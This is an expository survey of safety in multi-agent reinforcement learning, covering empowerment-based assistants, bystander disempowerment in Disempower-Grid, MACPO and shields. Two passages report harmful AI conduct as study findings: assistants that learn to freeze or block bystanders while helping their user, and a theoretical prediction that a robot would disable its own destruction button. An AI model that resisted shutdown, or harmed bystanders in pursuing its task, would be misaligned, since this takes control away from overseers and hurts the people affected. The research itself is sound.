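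That decision is reasonable for small inconveniences, especially if the people affected benefit from the work and have agreed to the slack. It is hard to defend for injuries or blocked fire exits. Slack limits how much task performance the agent can give up, and other people bear whatever harm remains. A constrained decision process limits the harm instead, so task performance suffers whenever the two conflict.

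The right order may also vary from place to place. *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025) describes a planner that uses a different order of objectives in each context. It makes a plan for each context, combines the plans, and changes the lower-priority ones if the combination would prevent the agent from reaching its goal. A warehouse robot could prioritize speed in an empty aisle and keeping the way clear where many people walk.

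This makes the order more flexible, but someone still has to choose it well. In one of Rustagi's examples, a semi-autonomous car puts pedestrian safety first in urban areas but ranks it below avoiding uneven road surfaces in a construction zone. Construction zones often have workers on foot, so a car that followed this order might steer towards a worker to avoid a pothole. A fixed limit on the risk to people in every context would rule this out and still let the planner reorder the other objectives.

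## Disempower-Grid: helping one person at a bystander's cost

The considerate reward in Craft-World requires a value function for everyone it protects, but a designer rarely knows what strangers want. Some researchers avoid this problem by training an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, meaning their influence over their surroundings, whatever that person is trying to do.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) examines how such an assistant affects other people nearby. The assistant serves only one person, the user, but a second person, the bystander, shares the space. The assistant often reduced the bystander's influence while helping the user. Because its reward depended only on the user, it had no incentive either to harm the bystander or to spare them.

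### Influence in bits

Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005. Yang and colleagues use a version called effective empowerment. For person i in state s, it is

Eᵢ(s) = I(A₀, …, A_{H−1}; S_H | S₀ = s),

where A₀ to A_{H−1} are the person's next H actions and S_H is the state that results. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. If the same thing happens whatever the person does, empowerment is zero.

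Suppose a person can move north, south, east or west or stay put, chooses each action equally often, and looks one step ahead (H = 1). On open floor the five actions lead to five different cells, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a narrow east–west hallway, moving north or south only hits a wall, so three of the five actions leave the person in the same cell. Empowerment is then

2 × (1/5) log₂ 5 + (3/5) log₂ (5/3) = 1.37 bits.

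If someone pushes a box into the hallway on the east side, only a move west changes anything, and empowerment falls to 0.72 bits. A second box on the west side reduces it to zero.

Klyubin's original measure, now often called potential empowerment, is the highest value the person could achieve by choosing actions in the best proportions. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of a ten-by-ten maze, where five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells). *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiker to explain how potential and effective empowerment differ. Potential empowerment is highest at the peak, where many trails begin, while effective empowerment measures how much the hiker actually uses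 the choice of trails.

Empowerment can detect losses that reachability penalties miss. Suppose an assistant carries a bystander back and forth between two rooms on its own schedule. The bystander still reaches both rooms, but nothing they do affects which room they are in, so their empowerment is zero.

### Assistants for a single person

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained an assistant on its ordinary reward plus a weight times the user's empowerment. In one test, blocks trapped a simulated person in the centre of a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. The person reached the goal in all 100 trials. The team also tested goal inference, in which the assistant guesses the goal from the person's movements. When any cell could be the goal, goal inference succeeded only half the time, because the assistant sometimes put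 a block on the goal itself. With two candidate goals, one of them correct, it always succeeded, and the person needed 2.57 steps on average instead of 4.8.

The team also tested assistants with twenty people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. The assistants could override the players' controls. Participants landed successfully in 17 per cent of attempts with an ordinary assistant and in 33 per cent with one trained to empower them. To keep up with live play, the researchers roughly approximated empowerment by measuring the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random continuations. Giving this bonus too much weight made the assistant hover, which preserved the player's options but prevented them from landing.

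In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues estimated effective empowerment with neural networks, which let them train assistants in larger environments. In a cramped kitchen in the game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 points with their assistant and 69 with one that acted at random. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extends the approach to coding assistants, again with a simulated user.

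All three studies considered a single person. Myers and colleagues acknowledged that designers must decide whom to empower, and that the choice matters because power is already unequally distributed. Yang and colleagues gave the example of a coding assistant that suggests infrastructure changes to help one developer but breaks others' workflows.

### Defining the bystander's loss

An assistant affects people over a whole episode, so Yang and colleagues add up each person's empowerment at every step, with the usual discount for later steps. Call the expected total Jᵢ(π), where π is the assistant's policy. The bystander's disempowerment is

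D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π_A),

where π_A is the trained assistant and π_ref is a reference assistant in the same environment. The user and bystander follow the same policies in both cases. If D_B is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. For example, suppose the bystander spends ten steps in the hallway. With the reference assistant the hallway stays open, and with the trained one a box blocks the east side. Ignoring the discount, the bystander loses 10 × (1.37 − 0.72) = 6.5 bits.

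The baseline in the experiments is an assistant that acts at random. This separates the effect of training from the effect of having an assistant present, but it doesn't show whether the bystander would be better off with no assistant. A random assistant may occasionally clear a path for the bystander. Suppose the bystander's total is 20 bits with no assistant, 26 with a random one and 23 with the trained one. By the definition, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander by 3 bits, even though the bystander has more influence than with no assistant.

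The paper's main theorem concerns trade-off actions, which help the user and hurt the bystander. An action counts as one if, compared with the reference assistant, it raises the user's present and future empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, both greater than zero. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant chooses such actions than the reference would, summed over the states it visits. Let ε_out be the most that the bystander gains from everything else the assistant does. According to the theorem, the bystander ends up disempowered if

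η δ_B > ε_out.

Suppose the trained assistant begins every episode by pushing a box into the hallway, while the reference does so in one in four. Then η is 0.75. If the bystander loses at least 4 bits over the episode from the push, the left side is 3. The bystander loses overall unless the assistant's other actions restore at least 3 bits.

The theorem gives a precise condition for this harm, which requires no malice, only a reward that favors trade-off actions. It is less useful for predicting which rooms or assistants will cause harm, because a designer needs to know how the trained assistant affects both people before checking the condition. Adding up the harm from several actions in a row can also count the same harm more than once, because the harm assigned to each action already includes its later consequences.

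### From 27 to 96 per cent

To measure how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small gridworlds with a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and bystander each earn a point for reaching their own goal, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. Their rewards are independent, so neither needs the other to fail. Both follow A*, a standard route-planning algorithm, and only the assistant learns.

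The main experiment used five-by-five grids and a horizon of H = 3, with 100 layouts generated for each of four levels of assistant capability. The levels differed in how the assistant could move boxes and whether it could freeze the bystander. An assistant with a body had to walk up to a box to move it, while one without a body could move any box on the grid. Each assistant trained for 1.25 million steps on one of two objectives. Its reward at every step was the user's empowerment under empowerment maximisation, while goal inference rewarded it for making the user likely to reach their goal. The goal-inference assistant could observe the goal, so it did not face the ambiguity that had caused problems for goal inference in Du's experiments.

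The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on capability and objective. (The caption of the paper's results table has "user" here, but the text makes clear that this means the bystander.) With 100 layouts, the margin of error on the 27 per cent rate is about nine percentage points, so chance does not explain the range. The rate also differed greatly between the two objectives on identical layouts, so whether the bystander loses empowerment depends on what the designer rewards as well as on the walls and boxes.

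Giving the assistant the power to freeze the bystander raised the rate of disempowerment under goal inference but lowered it under empowerment maximisation, so more capable assistants did not always do more harm. The rates alone do not show why, but one possible explanation is that an assistant helping the user reach a particular destination can freeze the bystander to keep them out of the user's way, and incurs no penalty for doing so. An assistant that maximises the user's options may have less reason to do this, since a bystander frozen in a hallway also blocks the user. Freezing may also replace some box moves, and a freeze wears off while a misplaced box stays where it is. Testing these explanations would require counting how often each assistant froze the bystander, where it did so and which box moves the freezes replaced.

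The layouts make disempowerment more likely, so the percentages do not estimate how often assistants disempower people in ordinary rooms. The layout generator places the user in a cell with few open neighbours and puts boxes next to them, so the user starts out nearly trapped. It then places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path to their goal. The assistant can therefore help the user a lot, while the bystander starts with a clear route that they could lose. The definition of disempowerment also counts any loss above zero, so a high rate could include many small losses.

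### How bystanders lost their influence

An earlier version of the paper presents four hand-designed examples, each with a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time.

In the first, the assistant had a body and could push and pull boxes. It pushed a box to its right, which freed the user but blocked the bystander's way out of the hallway. Stepping aside without touching the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but its reward gave it no incentive to do so.

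The second assistant could only push, so some of its moves were irreversible. It helped the user less than the first assistant did but disempowered the bystander about as much. Limiting what an assistant can do may therefore reduce its help to the user more than it reduces the harm to others.

The third assistant could move any box on the grid remotely. It had no body, so it could not get in anyone's way itself, but the bystander still lost influence.

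The fourth could also freeze the bystander for four steps. It learned to do this increasingly often during training, although its only objective was to empower the user. Because empowerment was calculated over a three-step horizon, a bystander had none at the start of a four-step freeze. The example shows that an assistant can learn to immobilise a bystander, but not that it usually will, since the larger experiment found that the option to freeze lowered the overall rate under this objective.

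The team then varied the first example by moving the goals and a key that people had to collect before entering them. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and prevented the assistant from pushing the box across. The disempowerment persisted even when the user and bystander had different goals, so it resulted from the hallway and the assistant's ability to block it, not from competition for the same destination.

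### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, J_U + J_B. Tessa van der Heiden and colleagues proposed this joint objective in 2020 to help teams of agents coordinate. It resembles the considerate reward with equal caring coefficients, except that it measures people's influence instead of what they value.

Yang and colleagues tried it on the 106 layouts in which the bystander had lost influence. The bystander's empowerment now rose in 52 per cent of them and did not change significantly in the other 48 per cent. An appendix to the earlier version reverses these percentages, with 51 layouts showing an increase and 55 in which the bystander was still disempowered, so "about half" is the safest description. Where the bystander gained, their empowerment finished only about 2 per cent above its level with a random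 assistant. In the remaining layouts it finished 0.6 per cent below that level, which could be chance.

Across the 106 layouts, the joint objective significantly reduced the user's reward and increased the bystander's, compared with an assistant that empowered only the user. In the one layout that the paper examines in detail, however, both people did better than with a random assistant. The user's loss is hard to interpret, because part of the user's original reward may have depended on keeping the bystander out of the way. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this tradeoff is worthwhile, since that depends on whose interests the assistant ought to serve. They add that the method would be difficult to use with many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what actions each of them can take.

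A plain sum has another weakness, which is that a large gain for the user can outweigh the loss of a bystander's last option. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a combination that resists this. They first measure each person's power Iₕ by how reliably that person could attain a wide range of possible goals. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. They then combine the powers of everyone affected as

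P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ Iₕ),

where the sum runs over people and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power.

Suppose an assistant can leave the user with 3 bits of power and the bystander with 1, or the user with 5 and the bystander with none. The plain sum is higher for the second outcome, 5 versus 4. With ξ = 1, P is 0.68 for the first outcome and −0.04 for the second, so the assistant chooses the first. No increase in the user's power could make up for taking away the bystander's one bit.

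Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of desirable properties and analyse it in simple theoretical situations, but they have not trained an agent with it. One uncomfortable prediction is that a robot with this objective would usually let people pause it but disable a button that destroys it, because destroying it would permanently take away the power its help gives people.

### Lost options and lost goals

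The simulated people in Disempower-Grid never adapt, because Yang and colleagues fixed their behaviour to show that disempowerment can occur even in a simple setting. A real bystander could complain to the user, learn to avoid the assistant or push the box back. Some of these responses would reduce the harm, but a person who stops using the hallway might lose more than the simulation shows.

The program's estimate of empowerment also differs from the definition. If a route planner always takes the same first step from a given state, the influence of that step can't be measured. The program therefore tries every possible first action equally often. Everyone else moves at random during that step, and then everyone, including the assistant, moves at random for the remaining steps. As a result, the estimate reflects where the boxes and people are now, but not what the trained assistant is about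 to do. An assistant that reliably clears the hallway whenever the bystander approaches gets no credit until it has moved the box.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) criticises empowerment for depending on an arbitrary horizon, H, measured in steps. With H = 3, a person in the centre of an empty five-by-five grid can reach 21 of the 25 cells. In an office building, empowerment with the same horizon would not reflect a blocked exit at the end of a corridor until the bystander had almost reached it.

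A more basic limitation is that the measure does not account for what the bystander wants. Suppose a bystander in the centre of the grid wants only to reach one particular cell, and the assistant puts a box on it. The number of reachable cells falls from 21 to 20, and potential empowerment falls only from 4.39 to 4.32 bits, even though the bystander has lost the one thing they wanted. Conversely, someone who is content to sit in a corner could lose half their reachable cells without minding, although their potential empowerment would fall by a full bit. Spare options are more valuable in Disempower-Grid, where new goals keep appearing, than they would be to a person with one fixed aim.

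Because the method ignores goals, it can be used with strangers, but it can also serve them badly. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that an assistant that maximises empowerment may choose controls that affect many irrelevant things over controls that would let a person attain every goal they might have. In simulations of random one-step environments, they compared empowerment with a measure of goal attainment and a measure of how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal. The three measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. Ji and colleagues reach a more favourable result for small worlds with discrete states, where high potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a new task if the possible tasks are spread evenly.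 The guarantee can fail completely when some tasks are much more likely than others.

Studies of real assistants have concentrated on other kinds of harm to bystanders. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of language-model assistants that were built around one user but came to involve other people. It records 123 instances of someone else's involvement. In 100 of these, the other person dealt with the assistant directly, for example by sharing an account or receiving its messages. The remaining 23 concerned people who did not use the assistant. In eight, it handled information about them, and in fifteen it picked up their voice or image or exposed them to its outputs or actions. The resulting problems include leaks of private information and assistants that mistake a bystander's speech for the user's. A measure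 that counts the cells a person can reach would not detect either problem.

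## Team training and shields: safety that depends on joint actions

The assistants in Disempower-Grid learned while the people around them followed fixed rules. In a team of robots, every member may be learning, so a robot's partners can become more dangerous during training. But the developer controls all of them, and can coordinate how they learn or give them a shield, which blocks actions that could break a safety rule. Some of these methods have mathematical guarantees, though most guarantees apply only if the developer controls the whole team.

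### Two robots at a doorway

Suppose robots A and B reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, and each can go or wait. They collide only if both go, so whether going is safe for one robot depends on what the other does. Forbidding "go" for both robots prevents the collision but also rules out the two safe joint actions in which one goes and the other waits.

In the version of the constrained Markov game that Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, use for robot teams, the agents share one reward R, but each agent i has its own cost cᵢ and budget dᵢ. The task is to find the policies that together

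maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aᵢ,ₜ) ] ≤ dᵢ for every agent i.

The reward depends on the joint action aₜ, but each agent's cost depends only on the state and its own action, so another agent can raise that cost only by changing the next state. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light, which may not endanger other cars immediately but can cause dangerous traffic soon afterwards. In the doorway, the game can record a collision in the next state and assign both robots a cost there.

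A designer can also set one budget for the whole team. If two robots share a limit of four scraped shelves a day, one robot is allowed to scrape all four, which individual limits of two would forbid. Individual budgets suit resources that belong to one agent. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, use the example of a wireless network whose transmitters try to maximise the total data sent, each within its own transmission budget. A shared budget suits harms that can't be attributed to one agent, such as damage to a package that three robots carry together. The training algorithm then has to determine which agents' behaviour to change.

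When each player has its own reward, the usual target is a constrained equilibrium. This is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every player meets its constraints and none can get more reward by changing only its own policy to another that also meets them.

An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome. Suppose robots A and B independently go with probabilities p and q, so they collide with probability pq. Each earns 1 point whenever it goes and has a budget of 0.05 expected collisions per episode. Every pair with pq = 0.05 is an equilibrium, because neither robot can go more often without exceeding its budget. If both go 22 per cent of the time, together they earn about 0.45 points per episode. If A always goes and B goes 5 per cent of the time, they earn 1.05. A team with a common reward would prefer the higher total, but two self-interested players could remain at the lower one,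 or at a third equilibrium in which A does nearly all the waiting. A traffic light visible to both would let them alternate and together earn 1 point per episode without any collisions.

Dai and colleagues note that some methods for games like these provably converge to an equilibrium but require every agent to observe the entire state. Their own algorithm needs information only from nearby agents. They aim for a weaker result, a point at which small changes to the policies no longer help, and analyse the algorithm only for cooperative teams.

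### Updating the team one agent at a time

Gu and colleagues proposed two training algorithms for cooperative teams. Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) extends constrained policy optimisation, a 2017 method that keeps a single agent's cost close to its limit throughout training. MAPPO-Lagrangian instead uses a weighted penalty on cost. In both algorithms, the agents update their policies one after another.

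The doorway example shows why the order of updates matters. Suppose the team earns 1 point if one robot goes through and loses 10 if they collide. If both robots almost always wait, each robot's data show that going is worth 1 point more than waiting. If both update at once, both start going and they collide. If A updates first, B's update can account for A's new behaviour. With A going, the team's result would drop by 11 points, from +1 to −10, if B went too, so B keeps waiting. The value of both robots going is the sum of these two changes, 1 − 11 = −10. A general version of this sum lets the algorithm split a team decision into individual ones.

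One round of MACPO works as follows:

1. The team runs its current policies and records what happens.
2. One neural network estimates the future shared reward, and other networks estimate each agent's future costs.
3. The algorithm puts the agents in random order.
4. The first agent updates its policy.
5. Each later agent reweights the reward data to reflect the new policies of the agents before it, then updates its own.

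For each agent, the algorithm looks for the change Δ in the parameters of its neural network that will

maximise g·Δ

subject to k + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

Here g and b are the estimated slopes of the reward and the cost, and k is the current cost minus the budget. If the agent is 0.03 under budget, k is −0.03, and the change may raise the estimated cost by at most 0.03. The last condition, the trust region, limits how much the policy may change in one update. The matrix H converts a change in parameters into an approximate change in behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how much two probability distributions differ. If the result is still over budget, the algorithm makes a recovery update that only lowers the cost.

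MAPPO-Lagrangian is simpler because it does not need H. It subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and limits large policy changes by clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion. It resets λ to zero at the start of each agent's turn. Gu and colleagues used five gradient steps per turn and acknowledge that this can be too few to meet the constraint early in training.

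### What the guarantee covers

Gu and colleagues state a theorem for an idealised version of MACPO. If the team starts within every budget, it stays within them all after each update, and its expected reward never falls. The theorem assumes that all agents share a reward and follow the procedure, and that the algorithm knows the exact value of every action and can limit each policy's change in every state.

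The safety half depends on a bound on how much agent i's cost can rise when the whole team changes:

new cost ≤ old cost + Lᵢ + νᵢ Σⱼ KL(old policy of j, new policy of j).

Lᵢ is the estimated effect of agent i's own change, and the last term allows for all the agents' changes. The constant νᵢ is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest difference that any one action of agent i makes to its expected cost.

This bound can fail in the doorway example. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5, A always goes, and B goes in 10 per cent of episodes. A collision gives A a cost of 1 point in the next step, so A's expected cost is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. B then starts going in 20 per cent of episodes, and A's expected cost rises to 0.10. Since A has not changed, Lᵢ is zero. The largest difference A's action makes is 0.05, so νᵢ is 0.4, and the KL divergence of B's change is 0.037. The bound allows A's expected cost to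 rise by only 0.015, but that cost rises by 0.05.

The error arises because the proof evaluates A's actions against B's old behaviour, which leaves out the direct effect of B's new policy on A's cost. For small changes, that effect is proportional to the change in B's policy, while the allowance is proportional to the square of that change. A sound proof would have to estimate how each agent's update affects its teammates' costs as well as its own.

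The practical algorithm weakens the guarantee further because it limits the average policy change over sampled states rather than the change in every state, approximates reward and cost as linear near the current policy, and estimates both from limited data. Even a correct theorem would cover only expected costs.

In the main benchmark, Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, the agents control different parts of the same simulated robot. In one set of tasks, a four-legged robot runs along a corridor and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it comes within 1.8 metres of a wall or topples over. Over five training runs per task, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian brought the costs close to zero, even when they started with unsafe policies. Three algorithms without constraints often broke the limits. One of them, HAPPO, earned at least as much reward as the constrained methods on every task, so safety came with some loss of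 reward. The benchmark is also an easy case for team training because the agents share a goal and are never replaced by unfamiliar ones.

### Dividing the cost of a shared mistake

When three robots push a package into an obstacle, it isn't obvious how to divide responsibility for the collision among them. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes a case in which one robot should push sideways to steer around the obstacle while the other two keep pushing towards the goal. If training penalises all three equally, their corrections conflict and the package gets stuck.

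SafeDiSTL starts from a rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measurements may change over time. The rule might require the package to stay clear of obstacles for the whole episode. The rule's margin is the smallest gap between the package and an obstacle, which is negative if they overlap. The episode's cost is the worst overlap, and each step's cost is the amount by which it increases the worst overlap so far. If the package overlaps an obstacle by 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 metres in successive steps, the step costs are 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, totalling 0.4.

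The algorithm then divides each step's cost among the robots. It uses a simulator that can calculate how a small change in any robot's action would alter the margin over the whole episode. If zᵢ is the size of that effect for robot i, its share is

wᵢ = zᵢ / Σⱼ zⱼ.

Robots with effects of 6, 3 and 1 receive 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the cost. RECON, the blame method for warehouse robots, instead compares what each robot could have changed. Neither calculation fully accounts for fault. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that zᵢ measures the size of an effect but not its direction, so a robot that pushes hard away from the obstacle can receive as large a share as one that pushes towards it.

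The researchers tested the method on this transport task, with six training runs per algorithm and 500 test episodes for each number of obstacles. Safe success means the package reached the goal without touching an obstacle. MAPPO is the version without a safety constraint.

| Obstacles | SafeDiSTL | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 35.6% | 7.0% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Two | 16.2% | 4.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
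| Three | 3.5% | 2.2% | 0% | 1.0% |

SafeDiSTL is clearly better with one obstacle, but it still fails in nearly two-thirds of attempts, which is too often for commercial use. With three obstacles, the package touched something in 83 per cent of SafeDiSTL's episodes, slightly more often than with MAPPO-Lagrangian. MACPO never reached the goal and avoided contact in fewer than 10 per cent of episodes, which shows that its theorem implies little about a trained network. The comparison also changes both the algorithm and the way overlap is counted, since the older methods received a cost for overlap at every step and SafeDiSTL used the worst overlap.

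The results were better in a traffic simulation where six agents control how many vehicles enter a shared central area. All three constrained methods nearly eliminated overcrowding. SafeDiSTL completed 71.4 per cent as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO, compared with 47.6 per cent for MACPO and 42.5 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

### Rules in ordinary language

Someone still has to express each safety rule as a formula. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, let people write the rules in English instead. Their system, SMALL, uses one language model to shorten a rule to its essentials. An encoder, a model that turns text into lists of numbers, then measures how closely the rule matches a written description of what each agent observes. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, separately judges whether the agent is breaking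 the rule. The estimated cost is

ĉᵢ = vᵢ × max(0, mᵢ),

where vᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and mᵢ is the strength of the match. Training then uses this cost much as MAPPO-Lagrangian does.

In one test, two simulated four-legged robots had to reach targets while avoiding hazards and each other.

| Version | Reward | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO, no penalty for violations | 12.5 | 22.4 |
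| SMALL | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| SMALL with random numbers in place of the rule | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| SMALL without the yes-or-no judgement | 5.1 | 4.8 |

SMALL reduced violations by about three-quarters with a small loss of reward. The random-number version shows that the content of the rule mattered. Without the yes-or-no judgement, the robots received a penalty whenever a situation resembled the rule and became too cautious to earn much reward.

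HAPPO received the encoded rule as input, but its training gave no incentive to follow it, so the test does not show whether SMALL matches a well-designed cost formula. Wang and colleagues claim no formal guarantee. If the small language model misses a violation, the cost is zero and training does not discourage the violation. The written descriptions also come from a hand-built program that may fail if the sensors change.

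### From a rule to a shield

Agents trained by these methods can break a rule many times while they learn to follow it. A shield can prevent this from the start if its designer has an accurate model of the environment. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. For the doorway, the rule is

G ¬(A in doorway ∧ B in doorway),

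where G means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

A program first removes every state that breaks the rule. It then removes every state in which no joint action is certain to avoid the removed states, and repeats this step until there are no more to remove. In the remaining states, the shield allows only joint actions that are certain to keep the system within those states. The guarantee therefore applies to every run, not only on average.

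A central shield at the doorway allows three joint actions: both robots wait, only A goes, or only B goes. It has to check the robots' choices together before either moves, which requires communication. The number of joint actions also grows quickly as robots are added, and ten robots with five actions each have nearly 9.8 million.

Designers therefore try to give each robot its own list of allowed actions, so that every combination of choices from the lists is safe. Copying the actions from the central shield does not work, because the shield lets either robot go while the other waits. Both lists would then include "go", and the robots could collide. If each list includes only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, both robots must always wait.

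*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a compromise that Daniel Melcer and colleagues proposed in 2022. The method starts from one safe joint action and adds individual actions as long as every combination remains safe. If it starts with both robots waiting, it can add "go" to A's allowed actions, but then it can't add "go" to B's. A may go at any time, but B must always wait. This is safe, but it rules out B going while A waits, even when only B's task is urgent.

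### Learning a shield from collisions

In later work, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025), in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for a model or a written rule. Their agents learn which actions are safe from a signal that reports each violation. A neural network gives each action aᵢ of robot i a score Fᵢ between 0 and 1, and the robot's shield allows the action if its score exceeds 0.5. To train the scores, the algorithm combines them as

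F(s, a) = max( D(s, a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) ).

The algorithm trains F to be close to 1 for safe joint actions and close to 0 for unsafe ones. When two robots collide, the lowest of their scores has to fall, so at least one robot's shield learns to forbid its part of the collision. A separate network, D, can recognise safe combinations that the individual lists rule out, such as B going while A waits. The algorithm also scales each robot's scores so that the highest is always 1, which leaves every robot at least one allowed action.

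The researchers tested this with two simulated cooks in the game Overcooked. Over ten training runs in each of two kitchens, the shielded cooks learned to stop colliding and earned nearly as much reward as unshielded cooks, who were still colliding late in training. A third group received a large penalty for each collision and never learned to cook usefully.

Collisions have to occur before the shield can prevent them, so it offers no protection early in training. The method also requires that the agents cooperate, observe the whole environment and always have a safe joint action. A fast car may have no safe action if it detects an obstacle too late to stop.

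### Contracts between agents

Adalat and colleagues kept the written rule and the model but let agents rely on promises from their teammates. A contract assigns each agent an obligation, written in temporal logic. Before training, a program checks that the obligations together imply the team's safety rule and that every agent will always have an action that lets the team meet the obligations. It checks all the obligations at once, so two agents can each rely on the other's promise.

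A rule can have many safe contracts, and some allow better teamwork than others. During training, a selection algorithm tries different contracts, each for a block of episodes, and favours those that earn more reward. It chooses only from contracts that have passed the safety check, and switches only between episodes.

In the Pressure Plate task, a runner has to pass through two doors to reach a goal. Each door stays open only while another agent, a holder, stands on its plate. The safety rule requires the runner to have a way back whenever it is inside or beyond a door, until it reaches the goal. An ordinary shield for the runner has to allow for a holder leaving at any moment, so it keeps the runner away from both doors and the team can't finish the task. The shield can let the runner through if the holders promise, under a contract, to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the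 goal.

The researchers ran each method three times on each of six tasks. In three tasks, including Pressure Plate, no set of separate shields could enforce the chosen rule regardless of what teammates did. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more than agents with ordinary shields, and their results approached those of a team with central control. In one routing task, the program searched 4,097 candidate contracts and found 81 that were safe.

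### Shields for social norms

A shield can also encourage behaviour that a designer considers cooperative. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used shields that make undesirable actions less likely, and forbid an action completely only when it has no chance of meeting the rule. If π(a | s) is the original probability of action a in state s, the new probability is

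π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s),

where P(safe | s, a) is the estimated chance that the action is safe, and P(safe | s) is the average of those chances under the original policy.

Suppose a robot goes through a doorway with probability 0.8 and waits with probability 0.2. Going is safe half the time and waiting is always safe, so the robot's chance of acting safely is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. With the shield, the robot goes with probability 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.67, and its chance of acting safely rises to 0.67. However, it still takes the riskier action most of the time. Chatterji and Acar's guarantee is also relative, in that a shielded policy is at least as safe as the original according to the shield's own estimates.

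In their version of the Stag Hunt, agents on a grid can harvest plants alone for a small reward or hunt a stag together for a large one. An agent that tries to hunt alone loses points. Pairs of unshielded agents mostly harvested plants and caught an average of 0.09 stags per episode. With a shield that strongly favoured hunting together, they caught 77. Penalties for hunting alone also roughly doubled, from 5.5 to 11.1, because an agent that keeps trying to cooperate sometimes tries when its partner isn't ready.

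### When one player is a person

These experiments involved no human players, and most of the guarantees would not hold if one joined. MACPO limits how much each teammate changes between updates, but it cannot stop a person who has always waited at the door from suddenly running through it. A contract also cannot guarantee safety if a person has not agreed to it. In Pressure Plate, if a human holder steps off the plate, the door closes and the runner may be trapped.

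A designer can restore the guarantee by giving the person complete freedom and putting every restriction on the robot. At the doorway, the person may then go or wait, while the robot may only wait. This works even if the person is careless, but a robot that shares the doorway with a steady stream of visitors may never get through. The restrictions can also make a task impossible, as in Pressure Plate, where a runner that can't rely on its holders never reaches the goal.

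The robot can be less cautious if the designer assumes limits on what people do. In Adalat and colleagues' Car Platoon task, two controlled cars follow an uncontrolled lead car whose speed changes partly at random. The followers' shields have to allow for every movement the lead car could make in the model. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety similarly assumes a maximum braking rate for the car in front.

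As with the braking rate, the assumed limits determine how cautious the robot must be. Suppose a robot takes two steps to clear a doorway and a person can move one cell per step. The robot can safely enter if the person is at least three cells away. If people might run at two cells per step, it has to wait until they are at least five cells away.

Methods without a strict guarantee can be less restrictive. In SMALL's motorway test, five learning cars drove among five others that did not learn, under rules from the UK Highway Code. The learning cars still broke the rules sometimes, but much less often than cars without penalties, and in some cases they earned about 10 to 15 per cent less reward. The other cars did not adapt to the learning cars, whereas human drivers might.

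Chatterji and Acar came closest to testing a mixed group, by shielding between zero and five agents in a team of five. The team caught more stags when more of its agents had shields. The effect was strongest when all the agents shared one neural network, because training the shielded agents also changed the policy of the unshielded ones. A person's behaviour does not update this way, so the results for agents with separate networks are the most relevant. With separate networks, the same number of shields produced less cooperation.

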